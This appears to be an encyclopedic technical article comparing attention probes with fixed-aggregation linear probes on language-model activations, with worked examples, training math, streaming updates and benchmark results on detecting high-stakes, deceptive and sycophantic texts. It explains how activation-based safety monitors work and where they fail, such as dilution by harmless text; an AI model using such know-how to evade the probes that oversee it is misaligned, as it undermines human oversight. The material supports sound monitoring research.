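# Attention probes and fixed-aggregation linear probes: learned and fixed ways of combining token positions

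## What does a probe read, and why must token positions be combined?

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on the internal activations of a neural network while leaving the network unchanged. On a language model, a probe can estimate whether an email is spam, whether an answer is false or whether a request seeks help with a cyberattack. Probes require little extra computation. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) point out in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that the model already computes its activations when it processes a text, so only the probe adds computation.

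A language model produces one activation vector for each token (a word or part of a word), but the label a probe predicts usually applies to the whole text. A probe for whole texts must therefore pool the token positions, which means combining them into one result. Fixed-aggregation linear probes pool by a rule chosen in advance, such as averaging, while attention probes learn from data how much weight to give each position.

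### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model gives each token a starting vector, its embedding, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer contains an attention block, which mixes information from other positions into the vector at a given position, and a feed-forward block, which transforms the vector at each position separately. Both blocks add their output to the existing vector. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, define the activation at a token as the sum of its embedding and the outputs of all blocks up to and including the chosen layer. In the models they study, the activation has several thousand coordinates.

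Let $x_j$ stand for the activation of token $j$ at one layer and $d$ for its number of coordinates. Researchers often read activations from a single middle layer. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) used cross-validation on their training data to choose layer 31 of the 80 in Meta's Llama-3.3-70B.

An activation reflects more than the token at its own position. In decoder models, which most chat systems use, the output at position $i$ depends only on tokens 1 to $i$. *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026) calls this restriction masked self-attention. In an example from *The Token Not Taken* (2026) with the tokens "refund", "order" and "please", the vector at "please" combines information from all three.

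Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, observed the same thing in real models. They found a direction in activation space that separates positive from negative sentiment, and followed it through the layers of GPT-2 small. At negated words such as "fail" in "You never fail", the reading was negative in the first couple of layers and positive a few layers later. They also found sentiment stored at commas, full stops and nouns that carry none of their own. Deleting the sentiment direction removed 76% of the model's above-chance accuracy on film-review sentences, and deletions at the commas accounted for 36%, nearly half of that loss.

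So a probe that reads a comma may pick up the tone of the clause before it. But only the last activation can depend on the entire text, as *Small Heads, Strong Decisions* (2026) notes, and an average includes many activations that depend only on the opening part. How much this matters may depend on whether the model generated the text. *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (Wang, Isola and Cheung, 2026) found that averaging over a prompt captured its meaning no better than single tokens near its end did, while averaging over text the model had generated captured meaning better than any single position did.

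### The linear probe

A linear probe scores an activation with a weighted sum of its coordinates:

$$s = w \cdot x + b$$

Here $w$ is a vector of $d$ learned weights and $b$ is a single learned number, the bias. The vector $w$ defines a direction, and the score measures how far the activation lies along it. The sigmoid function, $\sigma(s) = 1/(1+e^{-s})$, converts the score into an estimated probability between 0 and 1. A score of 0 becomes 0.5, 3 becomes 0.95 and −1 becomes 0.27. Training adjusts $w$ and $b$ to reduce the cross-entropy loss, which penalises confident wrong answers most heavily.

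Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, proposed linear probes for image classifiers and compared them to thermometers placed at many points in a network. They added that training a linear probe on fixed features is a convex problem, so the optimiser cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum.

A linear probe measures how much of the information in a layer a weighted sum can use, so a poor score does not prove that the information is absent. Later layers of a network cannot hold more information about the input than earlier ones, because everything they hold passed through those earlier layers. Yet in ResNet-50, a well-known image classifier, Alain and Bengio found that the error of their probes fell from 99% at the input to 31% at the last block they probed. The network had rearranged the information into a form that a weighted sum can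 use.

A good score also does not prove that the model uses the direction the probe has found. Sadeghi and Becker compared the best direction for detecting a concept with the best direction for steering, which means adding a vector to the activations to change the model's behaviour. The two directions differed in 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept.

### Five fixed rules for one label

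A text of $n$ tokens yields $n$ activations, and $n$ varies from text to text, but $w$ has only $d$ weights. The training labels rarely help, since annotators tend to judge whole texts rather than individual tokens. Fujikawa and Sato (2026), in *Max-pooling Network Revisited*, treat this as multiple instance learning, in which each training example is a bag of items and only the bag has a label. Alain and Bengio faced a version of the problem with ResNet-50 and pooled over the height and width of the image before fitting a probe.

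Designers must also decide which tokens the probe uses. According to *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026), the most common choices are the last token of the context, the last token of the response and the average over the response.

The score of token $j$, without the bias, is $s_j = w \cdot x_j$. A fixed rule turns the scores $s_1, \dots, s_n$ into one number $S$, and the probe outputs $\sigma(S + b)$. For example, four tokens could have scores −1, −1, 3 and −1, with $b = 0$.

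| Rule | Formula for $S$ | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | $\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} s_j$ | 0 |
| Last token | $s_n$ | −1 |
| Maximum | $\max_j s_j$ | 3 |
| Maximum of rolling means, window of $T$ tokens | $\max_i \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} s_{i+t}$ | 1, with $T = 2$ |
| Exponential moving average, then maximum | $\max_j m_j$, where $m_j = \alpha s_j + (1-\alpha)\,m_{j-1}$ and $m_0 = 0$ | 1.125, with $\alpha = 0.5$ |

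The three possible two-token windows average −1, 1 and 1, so the largest rolling mean is 1. McKenzie and colleagues, who introduced the rule of taking the largest rolling mean to activation probes, used a 40-token window in their main comparison.

The moving average updates a running value at each token, giving half the weight to the new score and half to the old value. The running value starts at 0 and goes to −0.5, then to −0.75. It peaks at the third token, at 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × (−0.75) = 1.125, and drops to 0.0625 at the fourth. With a threshold at probability 0.5, the same four scores give a clear alarm under the maximum, no alarm under the last token and a tie under the mean.

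Cunningham, Peng and colleagues introduced the moving-average probe in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*. They train $w$ as an ordinary mean probe and use the moving average only at evaluation. They apply the sigmoid to each token score before averaging. The formula above, which follows Kramár and colleagues, applies it afterwards. In the example, sigmoid-first gives a peak of 0.58, and averaging first gives $\sigma(1.125)$, or 0.75. The difference grows with extreme scores, because the sigmoid caps each token at 1. With $\alpha = 0.5$, a single token can then add at most 0.5 to the running value, whereas a raw linear score has no upper limit.

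### Pooling before or after scoring

A designer can score every token and pool the scores, or pool the activations into one vector and score that. For the mean the order makes no difference, because a weighted sum passes straight through an average:

$$w \cdot \Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} x_j\Big) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w \cdot x_j$$

This identity lets Cunningham and colleagues store a single averaged vector per training text, which saves a great deal of memory. It also makes it possible to run the same probe token by token and draw a heatmap of where a score came from, as *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) does. The identity holds only for linear scores. If a sigmoid is applied to each token's score before averaging, the four example tokens average 0.44, while the sigmoid of their mean score is 0.5.

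With max pooling, the classifier depends on whether pooling comes before or after scoring. Pooling activations first takes the largest value of each coordinate separately, so the resulting vector may not match any token's activation. For example, the coordinate-wise maximum of the activations (2, 0) and (0, 2) is (2, 2). With weights (1, 1), both tokens score 2 but the pooled vector scores 4. With weights (1, −1), the higher-scoring token scores 2 but the pooled vector scores 0.

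"Max probe" thus has two meanings in the literature. McKenzie and colleagues take the maximum over scores, while *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (Tyagi and Heimersheim, 2026) pools the activations before scoring them. Fujikawa and Sato tested both orders with a small neural network in place of the linear probe. The order made little difference for mean pooling, but max pooling worked better when the network transformed each token before pooling.

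### Where the evidence sits

The mean suits evidence that runs through the whole text, such as tone or topic, because many weak readings add up and the noise in single tokens tends to cancel. It works badly when the evidence is confined to a short span. If a token with score 3 appears among three tokens with score −1, the mean is 0, but among 99 such tokens it falls to −0.96. This loss of a local signal among many irrelevant tokens is called dilution, and Cunningham and colleagues adopted the moving average to counter it.

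Reading the last token makes sense if the model has gathered the relevant information there, but it may not have. Cunningham and colleagues therefore also tried a suffix probe. They append a question asking whether the input contains harmful biological information and read the final token of that question. The model has to process the added text, so this probe takes more compute than the others.

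The maximum token score works well when the evidence is in one or two words. Irrelevant text around the decisive token doesn't lower the maximum, but a single spuriously high score can cause a false positive. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) describes the same trade-off for the coordinate-wise maximum.

Rolling means and the moving average lie in between, because they favour high scores that persist over neighbouring tokens. If two adjacent tokens both score 3, the highest two-token mean is 3, whereas a single 3 among scores of −1 gives a highest mean of 1. The settings matter a good deal. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the latest three tokens carry 87.5% of the moving average's weight, so it covers a far shorter stretch than a 40-token window.

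With all these rules, the designer must guess before training where the evidence will be. This can be hard even within one task. McKenzie and colleagues suspect that the stakes of a conversation usually depend on context from nearly every token, but that in one of their datasets of medical dialogues they may depend on a few specific words.

### How researchers score a probe

A probe outputs a number for each text and flags the text if that number is above a threshold. The false positive rate is the share of negative texts (for example, harmless ones) that the probe flags. The true positive rate, or recall, is the share of positive texts that it flags, and the false negative rate is the share that it misses. Lowering the threshold catches more positive texts but also flags more negative ones.

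The right threshold for a probe depends on how serious each kind of mistake is. Kramár and colleagues choose the threshold that minimises a weighted average of error rates on a validation set. They give a weight of 50 to false alarms on ordinary traffic, 5 to missed attacks, and 2 to false alarms on harmless security questions that resemble attacks.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not require choosing a threshold. It equals the probability that a randomly drawn positive text scores higher than a randomly drawn negative one, with ties counting half. If two positives score 2 and 0.5 and two negatives score 1 and −1, the positive scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Random scoring gives 0.5 on average, and perfect ranking gives 1.

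AUROC covers all thresholds, including many that no operator would use. If 100 texts in a million are harmful, a false positive rate of 1% means about 10,000 false alarms and at most 100 correct ones. Performance at a rate of 20% or 40% therefore matters little unless a second, more careful check follows. For this reason, researchers often also report the true positive rate at a 1% false positive rate. A probe can have a high AUROC and still miss many of the texts it should catch at that rate. McKenzie and colleagues report a mean AUROC above 0.91 for their probes, but at 1% false positives their best probe caught only 43% of the high-stakes texts. Cunningham and colleagues consider ordinary AUROC unreliable for this purpose and compute a version on a logarithmic scale, restricted to false positive rates between 0.1% and 10%.

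All of these numbers depend on the test texts. Under distribution shift, the texts a probe is used on after training differ systematically from its training texts, and a test under these conditions is called out-of-distribution. McKenzie and colleagues trained on conversations written by GPT-4o and tested on other collections, including real medical records. Kramár and colleagues trained on short inputs but also tested on harmless prompts averaging more than 900,000 tokens.

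A shift can make a probe worse without changing its AUROC. If every score in a new set of texts rises by the same amount, the ranking and the AUROC stay the same, but a threshold carried over from the old texts can flag far more harmless ones.

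## How does an attention probe learn which tokens to weight?

An attention probe learns from labelled texts which tokens tend to contain evidence for the label, so the designer does not have to guess. It has two learned vectors, while a linear probe has one. The value vector $v$ scores each token for the label, as $w$ does in a linear probe, and the query vector $q$ determines how much each score counts. Training adjusts both vectors together and still needs only one label per text.

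### From activations to one score

For token $j$ the probe computes a query score, $q \cdot x_j$, and a value score, $v \cdot x_j$. The softmax function then turns the query scores of all $n$ tokens into attention weights:

$$a_j = \frac{e^{q \cdot x_j}}{\sum_{k=1}^{n} e^{q \cdot x_k}}$$

The exponentials are all positive, and dividing by their sum makes the weights add up to 1. The output is the weighted sum of the value scores:

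$$S = \sum_{j=1}^{n} a_j \, (v \cdot x_j)$$

As with the fixed rules, $\sigma(S + b)$ is the estimated probability. Token $j$ contributes $a_j\,(v \cdot x_j)$, and these contributions sum to $S$.

Suppose the four tokens' value scores are the same as their linear probe scores, −1, −1, 3 and −1, and their query scores are 0, 0, 2 and 0.

| Token | Query score | Exponential | Attention weight | Value score | Contribution |
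|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.10 | −1 | −0.10 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.10 | −1 | −0.10 |
| 3 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.71 | 3 | 2.13 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 0.10 | −1 | −0.10 |

The unrounded contributions sum to 1.84, which gives a probability of 0.86 when $b = 0$. Averaging the same value scores instead gives 0, or a probability of 0.5.

The weights depend only on the differences between query scores. Adding 5 to every score multiplies every exponential by the same factor, which cancels in the division, so the query needs no bias term. A token whose query score is 2 higher than another's always receives $e^2$, or about 7.4, times as much weight.

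McKenzie and colleagues use exactly this form, as do Tyagi and Heimersheim. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) estimate whether a model's forecast is correct with probes that first take the weighted average of the activations, $\sum_j a_j x_j$, and then score that vector. As with the mean, the order of these two steps doesn't affect the result.

The terms "query" and "value" come from the attention blocks inside the language model. In such a block, every token has its own query vector, which the block compares with a key vector for each token it can draw on. A probe uses the same query for all texts and positions. If that constant query is $q'$ and a matrix $K$ produces the keys, the comparison is $q' \cdot (K x_j)$, which equals $(K^\top q') \cdot x_j$. The probe can therefore use a single vector $q = K^\top q'$ in place of the matrix and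 the constant query. *Attention Probes*, a 2025 post by Stepan Shabalin and Nora Belrose for the research group EleutherAI, describes the design as cross-attention with one learned query token. Their design also omits the separate value and output matrices of a normal attention block, since a probe produces only a few numbers.

### Several heads and a position bias

One query vector with its value vector forms a head. A probe can have several, each with its own softmax over the tokens, and add their outputs:

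$$S = \sum_{h=1}^{H} \sum_{j=1}^{n} a_{h,j} \, (v_h \cdot x_j)$$

A second head can detect a different kind of evidence. If its query scores are 2, 0, 0 and 0 and its value scores are −2, 0, 0 and 0, it puts 0.71 of its weight on the first token and outputs −1.42, which lowers the text's total from 1.84 to 0.42. In a misuse classifier, one head might respond to attack instructions and the other to signs of a legitimate classroom exercise. Extra heads help only if their queries differ. Two heads with the same query always have the same weights, so a single head with value vector $v_1 + v_2$ would produce the same output.

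Shuffling the activations would not change $S$ for a head like this, although each activation still carries some information about the original word order from the language model's own computation. EleutherAI adds a position bias, one learned number per head. The probe multiplies this number by the token's position and adds the result to the query score before the softmax. A positive bias favours late tokens and a negative one favours early tokens. With a zero query and a bias of about 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2, every token gets twice the weight of the token before it. The exponential moving average with $\alpha = 0.5$ discounts older tokens at the same rate.

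Kramár and colleagues pass each activation separately through a small neural network before the heads. The network has two layers of 100 units and uses the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero. It outputs a vector $y_j$ with 100 coordinates. Queries and values then act on $y_j$ instead of $x_j$, so even a single token's score is no longer a weighted sum of the activation's coordinates.

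### How training finds the query

Nobody tells the probe which tokens are informative. Gradient descent, which repeatedly shifts the parameters in the direction that reduces the loss, has to work this out from the labels of whole texts. Differentiating the formula for $S$ shows how it does so. For a single head, the effect of a small increase in one token's query score is

$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial (q \cdot x_j)} = a_j \, (v \cdot x_j - S)$$

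Putting more weight on a token raises the output if the token's value score is above the current output and lowers it if the score is below. With a zero query, each of the four tokens has a weight of 0.25, and $S$ is 0. The derivative is 0.75 for the third token and −0.25 for each of the others. If the text is a positive example, training pushes the third token's query score up and the others down. If the text is a negative example, the third token is a false alarm, so training pushes its query score down.

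But gradient descent cannot set query scores one at a time, because they all depend on the same vector. With $y$ for the label (1 or 0) and $p$ for the probe's current probability, one text changes the vectors in proportion to

$$\Delta q \propto (y - p) \sum_{j} a_j \, (v \cdot x_j - S)\, x_j \qquad\qquad \Delta v \propto (y - p) \sum_{j} a_j \, x_j$$

A training step on a positive text moves $q$ towards the activations of tokens with above-average value scores and away from the rest. Over thousands of texts, directions shared by informative tokens accumulate in $q$, while incidental directions partly cancel. A text that the probe already classifies correctly and confidently changes $q$ little, because $y - p$ is close to zero.

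The two updates depend on each other. The value vector learns mainly from tokens that already have weight, and the query learns to weight tokens differently only if their value scores differ, so the starting point matters. EleutherAI starts all queries at zero and the value vectors at random numbers, so the probe begins by averaging and moves away from the average only where this reduces the training loss. *ReLope* (2026), which predicts whether a model that takes both text and images will answer correctly, starts its query near zero for the same reason. The random value vectors are useful when there are several heads, because heads that began with identical queries and values would receive identical updates and stay identical.

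Softmax weights are also easier to train than a maximum. With a maximum, only the highest-scoring token affects the update, and *Attention-based Deep Multiple Instance Learning* (Ilse, Tomczak and Welling, 2018) cites vanishing gradients as a reason not to train on a maximum over items. A softmax never gives a token a weight of exactly zero, but a head that puts most of its weight on the wrong tokens early in training will learn very little from the others, because their tiny weights also shrink their effect on the update.

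Training a linear probe is a convex problem, but training an attention probe is not, because the weights that multiply $v$ depend nonlinearly on $q$. Runs with different random starting values can therefore produce different probes. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* handles this by training three probes and averaging their scores. Kramár and colleagues instead trained 100 probes per design and kept the one with the lowest validation error. Compared with a typical run, this lowered their weighted test error by 0.8 percentage points on average across designs, but the median gain was only 0.3 points.

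Training an attention probe also requires storing more data than training a mean probe. A mean probe needs only one stored average per text, but an attention probe's weighted average changes whenever $q$ changes, so the activation of every token has to remain available throughout training. Kramár and colleagues store these activations on disk and recommend this for probes that read a single layer, because it makes trying new designs much faster.

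### Fixed rules as special cases

Several fixed rules are attention probes with particular settings. The table applies them to the four value scores −1, −1, 3 and −1.

| Setting | Attention weights | Output | Equivalent rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero query, no position bias | 0.25 each | 0 | Mean |
| Zero query, very large positive position bias | Nearly all on token 4 | −1 | Last token |
| Query equal to $v/5$ | 0.19, 0.19, 0.43, 0.19 | 0.70 | Softmax probe with temperature 5 |
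| Query equal to $v$ times a very large number | Nearly all on token 3 | 3 | Maximum |

If $q$ is zero, every exponential is 1 and every weight is $1/n$, which gives the mean. A position bias of 5 is enough to approximate the last-token rule. Each step back divides the weight by $e^5$, or about 148, so the final token gets 99% of the weight.

Making the query longer without changing its direction concentrates the weights. In the original example with query scores 0, 0, 2 and 0, doubling the query raises the third token's weight from 0.71 to 0.95, and multiplying it by five raises it above 0.999. The probe then selects the token with the highest query score and returns its value score. That token may not be the one with the highest value score. The two are guaranteed to be the same only if the query points in the same direction as the value vector, in which case the probe becomes the maximum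 rule.

The softmax probe lies between the mean and the maximum. McKenzie and colleagues, who introduced it to activation probing, use one vector $w$ both to score the tokens and to weight them:

$$S = \sum_{j=1}^{n} a_j \, (w \cdot x_j), \qquad a_j = \frac{e^{(w \cdot x_j)/\phi}}{\sum_{k} e^{(w \cdot x_k)/\phi}}$$

They set the temperature $\phi$ to 5. A higher temperature weights the tokens more evenly, which moves the result towards the mean, while a lower one moves it towards the maximum. For the four tokens, the result is 0.70 at a temperature of 5 and 2.79 at a temperature of 1.

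This probe has no more learned parameters than a mean probe, but it is less flexible than an attention probe. It always gives the highest weights to the tokens with the highest scores, so its output can never fall below the unweighted mean of the scores. An attention probe can also give the most weight to tokens that count against the label. If the four query scores were 0, 0, 0 and 2, most of the weight would go to the last token, and the output would be −0.61. This could be useful when the last sentence of an alarming text shows that it is fiction.

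A single attention head cannot reproduce the rolling mean because it scores each token using only that token's activation and position, so it cannot compare the averages of neighbouring windows and choose the largest. Kramár and colleagues have a separate design for long inputs that uses attention weights to combine windows.

A probe that can represent a rule may still fail to learn it. EleutherAI found one group of datasets on which attention probes were not clearly better than last-token probes, even though a last-token probe is a special case of an attention probe.

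### Linear with fixed weights, nonlinear as a whole

In an attention probe, doubling every activation also changes the attention weights, so the output $S$ does not generally double. Doubling the activations in the original example gives value scores of −2, −2, 6 and −2 and query scores of 0, 0, 4 and 0. The third token's weight rises to 0.95, and $S$ becomes 5.58. If the weights were constant, $S$ would be a weighted sum of all the activations in the text and would double to 3.69.

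Features of a token can therefore multiply each other. A linear probe adds up the contributions of the features, so each feature counts for the same amount whatever else is present. In an attention head, the query can respond to one feature and the value vector to another. If two tokens both have a value score of 3, but the first has a query score of 0 and the second a query score of 2, the second gets 7.4 times the weight of the first.

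A token's weight also depends on the other tokens. Suppose we add a fifth token with a query score of 2 and a value score of −1. The third token's activation stays the same, but its weight falls from 0.71 to 0.42, and the output falls from 1.84 to 0.66. Under the mean, the extra token would lower the output only from 0 to −0.2.

### How many parameters each form has

A typical activation width is $d = 4096$, as in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. At that width and with one output, the forms compare as follows.

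| Probe | Calculation | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Mean or softmax probe | 4,096 + 1 | 4,097 |
| One attention head | 2 × 4,096 + 1 | 8,193 |
| Eight heads with position bias | 8 × (2 × 4,096 + 1) + 1 | 65,545 |
| Two 100-unit layers, then ten heads | 4,096 × 100 + 100 × 100 + 10 × 2 × 100 + 1 | 421,601 |

The single 1 at the end of each calculation is the output bias. The last row follows the design that Kramár and colleagues built for Gemini, but omits any biases inside the layers. This probe has about a hundred times as many parameters as the mean probe. The two added layers hold 419,600 of them, or 99.5% of the total, while the ten queries used to weight tokens hold 1,000 together. Comparing this probe with a mean probe therefore tests the added layers and the learned token weights at the same time.

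Even the largest of these probes needs far less computation than the language model. McKenzie and colleagues estimate that a language model performs roughly two operations per parameter for each token, or about 16 billion for a model with 8 billion parameters. One attention head in a probe needs about 16,000 per token.

### Scoring a text as it arrives

An attention block in a language model compares tokens with one another, so its computation grows with the square of the text's length. The softmax in a probe also covers the whole text, but Kramár and colleagues show that the probe doesn't have to recompute all the weights for each new token. Because the query is constant, the exponential for an old token stays the same and only the sum in the denominator changes.

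A head therefore needs to keep just two numbers, the sum of exponentials $Z$ and the current output $S$. When token $n$ arrives, the probe updates them:

$$Z_n = Z_{n-1} + e^{q \cdot x_n}, \qquad \beta_n = \frac{e^{q \cdot x_n}}{Z_n}, \qquad S_n = S_{n-1} + \beta_n \, (v \cdot x_n - S_{n-1})$$

Here $\beta_n$ is the attention weight of the newest token among those seen so far. The original example runs like this:

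| After token | $Z$ | $\beta$ | Running output $S$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.50 | −1 |
| 3 | 9.39 | 0.79 | 2.15 |
| 4 | 10.39 | 0.10 | 1.84 |

The final output is 1.84, the same as with the full formula. The probe can discard each activation after using it, and the total computation grows in proportion to the length of the text. With several heads, the probe keeps two numbers per head.

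The attention probe's update has the same form as the exponential moving average, except that the step size varies. A token with a high query score moves the output a lot, while an ordinary one moves it only slightly. Because $Z$ can only grow, the step for an ordinary token also shrinks as the text gets longer. Old evidence loses weight only when new tokens add to $Z$, whereas in a moving average it fades at a constant rate.

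The exponentials can overflow, since a query score of 89 is enough to produce one too large for a standard 32-bit floating-point number. Kramár and colleagues therefore store the logarithm of $Z$ and compute $\beta_n$ from the difference between the query score and that logarithm. This method requires a constant query, and they note that it does not work for probes that stack several layers of attention pooling.

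### Where the method comes from

Learned pooling of this kind is older than its use in misuse classifiers. Ilse and colleagues developed it for multiple instance learning. In one application, a microscope image of tissue is the labelled bag and small patches of the image are its items. They objected that the mean and the maximum leave nothing to train, and replaced them with a weighted average of item vectors $h_k$:

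$$a_k = \frac{\exp\{w^\top \tanh(V h_k)\}}{\sum_{j} \exp\{w^\top \tanh(V h_j)\}}$$

The matrix $V$ and the tanh function, which maps numbers to values between −1 and 1, form a hidden layer. An attention probe omits this layer and computes the query score directly as $q \cdot x_j$.

Ilse and colleagues point to a 2017 system by Qi and co-workers in which the simpler form, dot-product attention, did worse than taking the maximum. That result may be weak evidence about probes, because a language model has already transformed its activations through many nonlinear layers. For their image tasks, Ilse and colleagues had to train the network that produced the item vectors along with the pooling. They also assume that the items in a bag are unordered and independent of one another, whereas the tokens in a text are ordered and depend on one another.

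*What do you learn from context?* (Tenney, Xia and colleagues, 2019) used learned pooling to probe frozen language models, including BERT and the first GPT. Each task was to label given spans within a sentence, for example recognising "strawberry ice cream" as the thing eaten. The probe pooled the vectors inside each span with learned weights, and a two-layer network then predicted the label. The probe received only the vectors inside the spans, so any information about the rest of the sentence had to be already encoded in those vectors by the language model. A probe for whole texts can pool over every token, and the evidence it needs may be anywhere among thousands of them.

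*Attention, Please! Revisiting Attentive Probing Through the Lens of Efficiency* (2025) takes attention-based pooling methods from image classification, image retrieval and multiple instance learning, and compares them as probes of frozen vision models. One of these methods uses a single query, like the probes described here.

Recent work on language models credits the single-head attention probe to Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*. The paper mainly tested whether probes improve when they read the output of a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses an activation as a small number of active features. Most of its experiments, on 113 datasets, used only the last token. According to EleutherAI, the paper used the attention probe as an additional conventional method, and including it reduced how often the sparse-autoencoder probes did better.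 The idea was less new than this credit suggests, since Tenney and colleagues had pooled frozen activations with learned weights six years earlier. The newer probe is simpler, with a linear readout in place of a two-layer network, and it covers the whole prompt.

McKenzie and colleagues then compared the same single-head design with five other pooling rules for detecting high-stakes conversations. EleutherAI's post added multiple heads and the position bias, and Kramár and colleagues added the streaming update and the layers before the heads.

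Some papers use "attention probe" for a different design. The "Attention Probe" in *RL-Obfuscation* (2025) has separate query, key and value projections and applies causal self-attention, in which each token attends to the tokens before it. It returns one score per token instead of one per text. A token's weight in this design depends on which later token attends to it, whereas a constant query gives each token a single query score. This design also needs far more parameters. With projections to 64 dimensions, for example, the three matrices alone would have 786,432 parameters at $d = 4096$, compared with 8,193 for a complete single-head attention probe.

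## Do attention probes beat fixed rules on texts of ordinary length?

On texts of up to a few thousand tokens, attention probes usually do about as well as the better of two fixed rules, averaging over all tokens or using only the last one, and seldom do much better. EleutherAI concluded this from its own comparison, and the other published results mostly agree. Some of the larger reported gains come from comparing an attention probe with a badly trained linear probe.

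### Small and unstable leads over the mean

McKenzie and colleagues ran the most direct test, because all six of their pooling rules read the same layer of the same model. They trained the probes on about 8,000 texts written by GPT-4o, each roughly 20 to 200 words long. The six test sets covered chat transcripts, tool-use dialogues, two kinds of medical text, statements about mental health and prompts meant to provoke harmful answers. No text was longer than 4,000 tokens. GPT-4o labelled the texts, and the researchers discarded those it rated as ambiguous.

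They trained each probe three times. The attention probe had the highest mean AUROC on the development texts, above 0.95, so they chose it for their later experiments. On the test texts its mean was 0.916, and the softmax probe scored slightly higher. They describe the attention probe's improvement over the softmax and mean probes as small.

A reversal like this is common when researchers pick the best of several designs on one set of texts. The winner is partly the design that happened to suit those texts, so a small lead tends to shrink on other texts. Two of the six test sets had no development split. On one of them, the mental health statements, the softmax probe beat a fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and the attention probe did not. Learning a separate query, which the softmax probe doesn't do, therefore brought no clear benefit on these tasks. The error bars don't help much here because they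 reflect only the three training runs, not the choice of test texts.

*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* repeated part of this comparison on a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with training texts from the same GPT-4o collection. It also tested probes for deception and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief). The table gives AUROC on texts that differ from the training data. All three probes are forms of logistic regression, and the attention probe has one head.

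| Test set | Texts | Last token | Mean | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High stakes: Anthropic chat transcripts | 2,984 | 0.686 | 0.774 | 0.755 |
| Deception: AI Liar | 54 | 0.818 | 0.974 | 0.989 |
| Deception: Roleplaying | 742 | 0.554 | 0.706 | 0.657 |
| Sycophancy: arithmetic | 1,000 | 0.847 | 0.825 | 0.861 |

The mean probe beats the attention probe by 0.019 on the chat transcripts, although attention scored higher on held-out texts from the training collection (0.996 against 0.993). The attention probe's query may have fitted habits of GPT-4o's writing that do not recur in real conversations. The 95% intervals on the transcripts overlap slightly (0.76 to 0.79 for the mean, 0.74 to 0.77 for attention), but both probes scored the same texts, so an interval for the difference between them would be more informative.

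Even if a difference of this size were reliable, it would be hard to attribute to pooling, because the two probes were also trained differently. The mean probe had standardised inputs, a strong penalty on large weights and an optimiser that ran for up to 1,000 iterations, while the attention probe was trained for 200 steps with a different optimiser. Averaging three training runs helped the attention probe. The choice of layer favoured the mean probe, because the researchers selected the layer that worked best for a simple probe on averaged activations.

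Other differences between the two studies matter far more than the pooling rule. McKenzie and colleagues' attention probe reached about 0.96 on the same chat transcripts, roughly 0.2 higher than in the later study. Model size, which the later study suggests as the explanation, had a much smaller effect in McKenzie and colleagues' own tests, where attention probes averaged 0.916 over all six test sets with the 70-billion-parameter model and 0.887 with Llama-3.1-8B. Unless these transcripts are unusually sensitive to model size, much of the gap must come from other differences, such as the smaller training sample or the different choice of tokens and layer.

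### Evidence at the end, or in a few words

On the sycophancy texts, last-token and attention probes both beat the mean because the evidence is concentrated in one place. In each text, a self-described professor states a belief, such as 18 − 12 = 5, and asks what the assistant thinks. The replies follow a template and differ only in the final answer. In an 11-token reply, the mean gives the answer token 9% of the weight, and in a decoder model the tokens before it cannot carry information about the answer. The last token comes directly after the answer, and an attention probe can learn to give the answer token more weight.

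The best score on this test, 0.879, came from a last-token probe that was not trained in the usual sense. Its direction is the average activation of the sycophantic texts minus the average activation of the others. This difference of means scored 0.032 higher than logistic regression on the last token, while learned attention scored only 0.014 higher.

EleutherAI found the same dependence on the data across a wider range of tasks, using three layers each of two small models, Gemma 2B and Gemma 2 2B. Mean probes generally beat last-token probes on MOSAIC, a collection of datasets that includes news articles, product reviews, banking questions and computer code, but generally lost to them on a second collection, Neurons In A Haystack. On that second collection, a single-head attention probe was enough to beat the mean probe, but an eight-head probe had no clear advantage over the last-token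 probe.

Learned weights therefore offer some protection against choosing the wrong fixed rule. A designer can get similar protection with less compute by training a mean probe and a last-token probe and keeping whichever does better on validation data. A fair comparison would test the attention probe against the probe chosen this way, but most comparisons test it against each fixed rule separately.

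The protection also depends on whether the test tokens resemble those the query was trained on. The deception probes in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours* were trained on four fifths of a set of 306 true facts, with the rest held out for testing. Each fact appeared once under an instruction to be honest and once under an instruction to deceive, and the probes read a median of six tokens per text. In the AI Liar test, too, the answers are identical and only the instructions differ. Attention did well on it, though 54 texts are too few to distinguish 0.989 from 0.974. In the Roleplaying test, the lie is in the answer itself, and the answers in one example pair run to more than 80 tokens. Attention scored 0.049 below the mean probe there, possibly because a query trained on such short texts has little basis for weighting the tokens of a long invented excuse.

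An attention probe can also miss a decisive span in a short text. McKenzie and colleagues wrote prompts by hand to test their probe's limits. One is a request for a three-day itinerary for Barcelona, followed by a request for precise instructions on harassing people in the street. The harmless opening can lower the probe's score, a problem that is mild here but becomes serious in very long inputs.

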